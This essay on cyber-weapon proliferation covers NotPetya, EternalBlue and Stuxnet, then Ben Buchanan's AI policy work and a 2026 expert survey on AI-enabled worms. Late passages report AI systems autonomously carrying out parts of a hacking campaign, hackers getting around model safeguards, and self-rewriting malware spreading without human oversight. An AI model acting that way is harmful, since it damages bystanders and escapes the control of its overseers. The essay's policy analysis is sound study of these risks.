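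The two conditions apply to a whole weapon and how someone uses it. EternalBlue was only a means of getting into a machine. An NSA operator could choose which machine to enter and copy a few files from it, whereas WannaCry's makers attached the same exploit to code that chose its victims automatically. *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), on the blog CyberSecPolitics, criticised a draft of the paper for putting spying tools and attack tools in one category. The criticism is reasonable for targeting, because spying and destruction carry different risks for bystanders. It is less persuasive for reuse, because EternalBlue went from spying tool to attack tool within weeks of its publication.

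The paper separates the immediate harm of an attack from the harm done when someone else copies the weapon. To limit the second, the authors suggest that the attacker hide the code from those who might copy it, or disclose the flaws once the weapon has served its purpose so that others can fix them. Stuxnet did well at limiting immediate harm but badly at preventing copying. A handful of researchers at private companies took it apart in odd moments, and an imitation, IRONGATE, later appeared.

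### Whether NotPetya got away from its makers

Sandworm was clearly aiming at Ukraine. It is much less clear whether the hackers meant to hurt anyone else, or cared if they did.

Halstead and Righetti say that NotPetya's makers designed it to confine its damage to Ukraine. They cite the choice of M.E.Doc as the way in, and the worm's use of EternalBlue only within networks, while WannaCry also used it to spread between them. They think the harm to Russian companies was unforeseen. Anton Cherepanov, a researcher at the security company ESET, reached a similar conclusion from forensic evidence. He wrote that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities" and that it "went out of control". He also noticed that M.E.Doc had sent its customers a clean update shortly before the attack, which the hackers do not seem to have expected. A reviewer in Lawfare likewise describes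 the $10 billion of damage as a mistake.

Other evidence suggests that the makers accepted the spread. They chose a worm that nobody could steer after its release, and they attached it to a program that foreign companies also had to use if they paid taxes in Ukraine. In May 2017, Sandworm had sent other malware, XData, through the same server. It infected 134 victims, and a count at the time placed about 91 per cent of them in Ukraine and 3 per cent in Russia. If the hackers looked at those results, they knew that most of the harm would fall on Ukraine but that some would fall elsewhere, including in Russia. Craig Williams of the technology company Cisco goes further and argues that NotPetya was a warning to anyone who did business in Ukraine.

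At the Wilson Center, Buchanan called Russian hackers the most dangerous because of "the aggression and the risk tolerance" as well as their skill. Sandworm, a Russian group, had already shown some of these traits. In an interview with The CyberWire (2019), the journalist Andy Greenberg contrasted the "very, very targeted" Stuxnet with Sandworm's 2015 attack, which cut off power to a quarter of a million civilians.

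The two readings differ less than they seem to. Halstead and Righetti distinguish between the effects an attacker wants, the side effects it foresees and the side effects it does not. Sandworm wanted the damage in Ukraine. Some damage to foreign companies with Ukrainian offices was easy to foresee, and Sandworm went ahead anyway. The hackers may still have been surprised by how far the worm spread and how much it hurt Russian firms. The public evidence fits a group that took a large risk without working out how large it was. It does not show that the GRU wanted a global attack, and the harm to Rosneft makes that less likely.

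Sandworm's next major operation, BadRabbit in October 2017, used largely the same code as NotPetya, but its encryption was reversible and victims had to install it themselves by accepting a fake software update. It hit only about 200 targets. Maschmeyer sees this as an effort to correct earlier mistakes, which would support the idea that NotPetya went further than its makers had wanted. But by his own account, work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, before work on NotPetya, so its caution may not have been a lesson from NotPetya. About 65 per cent of BadRabbit's victims were also in Russia, so although its makers had limited the number of victims, they had done little to choose the right ones.

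### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer fits these operations into a broader theory, arguing that hackers who want to cause damage face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of an operation to its effects. Intensity combines the number of targets with the harm to each. Control covers both the systems the hackers have entered and the effects they produce through them. Increasing one tends to reduce the other two, because hackers depend on other people's systems and have to stay hidden while they learn how those systems work.

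Buchanan's evidence comes from Sandworm's campaign against Ukraine. The 2015 blackout took about 19 months to prepare. The 2016 blackout took 31 months and used more advanced code that could, in theory, have permanently damaged equipment. But the hackers got the network addresses wrong, and engineers restored power in an hour and a quarter. NotPetya took only six months and did far more damage, but its makers lost control of it. BadRabbit took 12 months, stayed small and achieved almost nothing.

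The pattern is suggestive, though it comes from a few operations by one group against one country. Wrong network addresses could indicate carelessness as easily as a trade-off. Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, objected in Lawfare that Maschmeyer's verdict of "limited utility" ignores several key factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer accepted that states can use cyber operations in many contexts, but maintained that the operations are less effective when a state's goals are more important and urgent.

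Maschmeyer and Buchanan largely agree about how hacking works. Both think that studying a target closely helps to confine the harm, though Maschmeyer adds that this takes time a government may not have. They disagree more about what hacking is worth. Buchanan thinks states gain by using it every day to change the situation in their favour. Maschmeyer grants that NotPetya weakened Ukraine's economy, but he points out that it led to sanctions and indictments against Russia, while Ukraine kept to its pro-European course. Maschmeyer's argument is stronger on this case, but one unusually clumsy operation cannot settle whether states benefit from years of quieter hacking.

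Stuxnet fits the theory too, and its budget suggests why stolen tools are so easy to misuse. Estimates collected by Halstead and Righetti put the whole operation at $1–2 billion, including intelligence work and tests on mock centrifuges. The code itself cost perhaps $3–20 million. Most of the rest of the work, including gathering the knowledge that made precision possible, doesn't come with a stolen tool. Halstead and Righetti estimate that EternalBlue cost the NSA $100,000 to $1 million to develop. Whoever picks up a leaked exploit saves that expense and about a year of work but learns nothing about the networks it will be used on, so in Maschmeyer's terms they gain speed but no control.

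Keeping a tool secret and confining its harm are therefore separate problems. The NSA's own use of EternalBlue caused nothing like WannaCry, but the agency's care could not limit what North Korea did with the exploit. Better secrecy at the NSA would have prevented that reuse, but it would not have made Sandworm more careful with its own access to M.E.Doc, which nobody had stolen or leaked. Buchanan gives an American example of the same failure to confine harm. In 2012, the internet went down across Syria, reportedly because an NSA spying operation had gone wrong. The agency was not trying to damage anything, and the outage did not depend on anyone else obtaining its tools.

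## How the argument carried into AI policy

Buchanan brought together his work on hacking and AI in a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) examines what machine learning would do for hackers. Machine learning software works out its own rules from examples or by trial and error, instead of following rules a programmer has written. The report cites both of Buchanan's books and uses NotPetya as one of its main cases, so Buchanan himself connects the two subjects here, though he wrote the report with four co-authors.

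### Automation and control

The report opens with two cases from the 1980s. A hacker in Hanover spent months typing commands by hand to steal American defence documents for the KGB, and the Morris worm disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours without anybody directing it. Automated attacks like the worm were fast but "often lacking nuance or control".

Much of the difference is due to the command channel, the link through which an attacker sends instructions to code already inside a victim's network. The Morris worm had none, because a channel would have slowed it and made its author easier to trace. The result was a "total loss of control", and the worm did far more damage than its author apparently intended. Agent.BTZ, which got into US military networks on USB drives in 2008, was still infecting computers around the world years later. The makers of Conficker, another 2008 worm, instructed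 millions of machines to contact the same criminal website on the same day. The traffic brought the site down, and nobody ever used the worm for a significant operation, possibly because it had spread too far and drawn too much attention.

Losing control of Conficker hurt the attackers as well as the bystanders. Many hackers therefore have a selfish reason to keep control of their code, and Buchanan and colleagues expected most to retain the command channel, partly as a fail-safe for situations the code could not handle. They thought attackers with a high tolerance for risk might do without it.

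They also thought that automated attacks had become more controllable over time. Their main example was CRASHOVERRIDE, the code behind the 2016 blackout in Ukraine, which could find circuit breakers and switch them by itself. In an attack a year earlier, human operators had clicked through the controls at each substation. The example is weaker than they suggest, because the wrong network addresses that Maschmeyer describes blunted the 2016 attack. The code could choose its targets more precisely than a worm could, but only if somebody had given it the right information.

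The authors thought machine learning would add little to an attack like NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars of damage with a common password-stealing tool and a known flaw. They also thought it was poorly suited to hacking in one respect, because a machine learning system needs a single measurable goal to improve against, while a hacking operation usually involves trade-offs, such as speed against stealth. This limitation also matters for bystanders, since a system rewarded only for the number of machines it enters would not learn to spare hospitals. But the authors suggested that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, might let attackers adjust the severity and timing of sabotage more finely. Whether this improved their control would depend on what they chose to reward.

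### A forecast that has aged

The report's main forecast was that most attackers would have no obvious need for machine learning, because existing automation worked well and the new techniques required data and rare expertise. The authors added that this might change if machine learning became more accessible, which is what happened. In 2020 they discussed GPT-3, an early large language model, as a tool for writing convincing phishing emails. They also wrote that the tools then available did not develop new exploits autonomously. According to Halstead and Righetti, general-purpose models were good at finding flaws by 2025 but still weak at writing exploits for them. They say exploit writing improved dramatically in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

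The forecast was reasonable for its time, but the conditions behind it no longer hold. A less prominent prediction has lasted better. The authors expected powerful states to benefit first and someone to then package the tools for novices, as had happened with earlier hacking kits. Buchanan made a similar point in 2018 when he said that hacking tools tend to flow from the state to the individual.

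### Computing power and the White House

By the end of 2020 Buchanan was more interested in what makes AI powerful than in what hackers might do with it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025 and published in January 2026, he recalled finding cyber operations interesting but limited, "a cat-and-mouse game between offense and defense", while AI seemed to him to be heading towards something bigger. Research on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power, convinced him. He argued in Foreign Affairs in 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. *The New Fire* (2022), his book with Andrew Imbrie, treats computing power, data and algorithms as the sources of modern AI, and hacking as one of several uses that states will find for it.

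Buchanan joined the White House in 2021 and worked with a small group of officials on restricting China's access to advanced chips. He later worked with the chief of staff's office and on domestic policy, and served as special advisor on AI. He left with the rest of the administration in January 2025 and has since moved to the School of Advanced International Studies at Johns Hopkins University.

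The chip export controls of October 2022 were the first major result. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that his view had always been "maximalist" and that he would have liked to restrict chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, sooner and more aggressively. He thought the best counterargument was that the government could not enforce the rules because the office in charge was chronically underfunded. He rejected that argument but wanted a larger enforcement staff.

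Buchanan and his colleagues justified the chip controls by talking about nuclear weapons and code-breaking, not his work on leaked hacking tools. He says the policy made sense even for someone who did not expect very powerful AI. The reasoning resembles a narrower point in *Nobody But Us*, that supercomputers are harder to steal than knowledge of a flaw. Chip controls protect a lead in hardware, but they don't protect the AI models trained on it, which are files that an insider or an intruder can copy.

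Buchanan is modest about what the controls achieve. He said the best defence of a lead in computing power is that "it buys us time", and that a government that wastes the time gets "zero points". His worry in that passage was slow adoption rather than leaks. He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented but Germany used more effectively in 1940, and he wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to adopt commercial models much faster. In 2017 he had advised using NOBUS capabilities sparingly. The two recommendations are compatible, since a commercial model is not a secret exploit, but his emphasis has moved a long way from restraint towards use.

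The AI Cyber Challenge connects his two subjects more directly. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines tried to hack each other and defend themselves. They could do both, but far less well than the best humans. In 2023 Buchanan pushed for a new contest using machine learning, which DARPA ran as the AI Cyber Challenge in 2024 and 2025. He took the results as a sign that machines could find flaws that people would then patch or exploit. Paying for machines that find and repair flaws serves the same end as disclosing zero-days, which he proposed in his first book, but doesn't require any intelligence agency to give up an exploit. This connection is inferred from the two proposals, and Buchanan did not give it as a reason for the contest.

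### Stolen models and self-rewriting malware

Both ways of losing control appear, though not under those names, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. Buchanan has said that "we worked on" it, which makes him one of the people behind the document but does not establish that he drafted any particular clause or that anyone was thinking of EternalBlue.

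The memorandum warns that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" American AI. It lists their methods as research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage. Hacking tools have also escaped through insiders and espionage. Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to identify where foreigners might compromise the AI supply chain and to reduce the risk. He also told the committee reviewing foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give outsiders access to the secrets of building powerful models.

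Those secrets include what the memorandum calls critical technical artifacts, meaning any information that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using a model's capabilities if someone other than the developer had it. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it behaves. EternalBlue was worth stealing for much the same reason, since the thief saves the cost of development. Losing a model might be worse, however. EternalBlue stopped working on any computer whose owner installed one Microsoft patch, but a stolen model that can find flaws could still find new ones after software makers had fixed the first batch.

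The White House also told officials to assess how dangerous the models were. It directed the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, to seek tests of at least two leading models before their release, including tests of whether they could help with offensive hacking. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests for the hacking risk. The Commerce tests were voluntary for the companies.

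The second failure comes up in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which lists uses that agencies must presume to be "high-impact". One is malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, in a way that risks unintended operation, autonomous spread or damage to critical infrastructure. This rule would apply to an American agency that wanted to release something like NotPetya with an AI system revising the code as it spread.

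The rule does not ban such software, and self-rewriting malware is not on the framework's separate list of prohibited uses, which includes removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. An agency would have to assess how the software might fail, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators, establish who was accountable and keep monitoring it. The agency was not supposed to go ahead unless the expected benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Agencies could obtain waivers.

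These demands are sensible for software that somebody can monitor and stop, but they fit a worm less well. The Morris worm's author could not have usefully carried out "ongoing monitoring", because he had no way to call the worm back. Testing is the hardest part, because the hidden dependencies between computers that Bellovin, Landau and Lin describe mean that a test network may leave out the connection that causes the harm.

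Agencies had 180 days to comply, until April 2025, three months after Biden left office. President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum in early June 2026. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House called the old memorandum outdated and said it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum promises respect for rights but gives agencies little guidance on how to provide it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read the new memorandum more favourably. He saw it and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs that an administration which had given technology firms a fairly free hand was becoming more careful.

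Protection against theft survived the change. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, the new memorandum also directs agencies to protect leading models from foreign adversaries, including from distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Distillation doesn't require stealing the weights, and it resembles the way Buckeye probably rebuilt American hacking tools from captured traffic. In both cases the owner exposes the capability by using it. The rule on self-rewriting malware is less certain to remain in force, because the framework that contained it had been issued under the memorandum that Trump rescinded.

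### An advantage for defence, eventually

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers. If a machine could spot every flaw in a program, developers would run it before releasing their software, and attackers would find much less to exploit. He credited Chris Rohlf of Meta with the most forceful version of this argument. He expected a "substantial transition period" first, because so many organisations don't follow even basic security advice.

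He already saw signs of change in both directions. Google's Big Sleep system had found significant zero-days, and Google was also using AI to patch flaws. Anthropic had reported that AI autonomously carried out key parts of a hacking campaign, which the company attributed to China. When he cited the report, Buchanan disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI and cybersecurity companies, and said he had no inside knowledge of it. The disclosure also matters for his advice that the government adopt AI faster, since such companies stand to gain if it does. But he believed in the importance of AI and computing power before he had these ties, and had argued for it publicly by 2020.

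The transition he described may be especially dangerous for old software. A developer can check new code before releasing it, but billions of devices already run code that nobody checked this way. Each flaw that a machine finds in that code still needs a patch, and someone has to install it. Criminals used Coruna to attack out-of-date iPhones through flaws that Apple had already fixed, so a better way of finding flaws would not have helped the phones' owners.

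### The evidence in 2026

The most detailed attempt to quantify the danger is a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran with the Forecasting Research Institute between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked what would happen if AI made it much easier to develop an "elite exploit", which they consider the hardest part of building a worm. An elite exploit, such as EternalBlue, takes over a machine without its user doing anything, gains extensive control and works on more than 10 million systems.

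Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Between 17 and 21 people answered in each round. Respondents estimated the risk first if AI stopped improving, and then if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit alone in three months and anyone could download the AI model without safeguards. The median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second scenario. Expected yearly damage from all such worms was two to five times as high. Halstead and Righetti summarise the overall increase in risk as three- to fivefold.

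That figure is conditional, so it does not measure how much AI has raised the risk. The sample was tiny, the respondents had read an earlier version of the report, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level hackers are. The respondents also expected the scenario to be years away, with a median date of 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, but they did not think the threshold had been reached when they published, since Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

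The survey mainly concerns a variant of the first failure, in which a hacker uses a good model to produce the equivalent of an NSA exploit instead of stealing one. The second failure would probably follow, since many of the new owners would not be careful. Between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers. But the estimates exclude worms that use AI to change their own code after release, which is the case that worried the framework's drafters.

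The case for keeping flaws secret also weakens as they become easier to find. The two estimates of how often outsiders rediscover a secret flaw date from 2017, before rival governments could set AI models to search the same software. As an illustration, if the yearly rate rose to 50 per cent, a secret flaw would have about a 3 per cent chance of going five years without being found by outsiders.

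Halstead and Righetti also asked about two ways of reducing the danger. A developer could keep the model proprietary and add safeguards against misuse, or give vetted defenders a four-month head start before letting anyone download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would lower the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Some pointed out that skilled attackers could probably get around the safeguards. Several doubted four months would be enough, and some argued that releasing the model afterwards would undo much of the benefit. A head start helps only if defenders use it, and Buchanan says the same about a lead in computing power.

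Some attackers were using AI before the survey closed. Besides Anthropic's report, Buchanan mentioned to ChinaTalk that OpenAI had described foreign hackers using its systems to help with their operations. He saw such reports as early evidence that AI can increase the speed and scale of hacking. They do not show how common these attacks are, so they leave open whether most attackers still manage without machine learning, as the 2020 report predicted. They do show that a capability can reach people its owner did not mean to equip, even without being stolen. The loss is less severe than with EternalBlue because a company can close a hacker's account, while the NSA could not recall a published exploit.

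It is harder to judge how AI would affect control over an attack's effects. NotPetya spread to whatever it could reach inside a victim's network, whether or not the victim was Ukrainian. An AI system directing a similar attack might be able to recognise a hospital from the files on its machines. That would protect the hospital only if the attacker had told the system to spare such places and the system reliably followed the instruction. Developers and governments can test for this reliability before a model's release, and the tests the White House requested in 2024 were to cover whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior".
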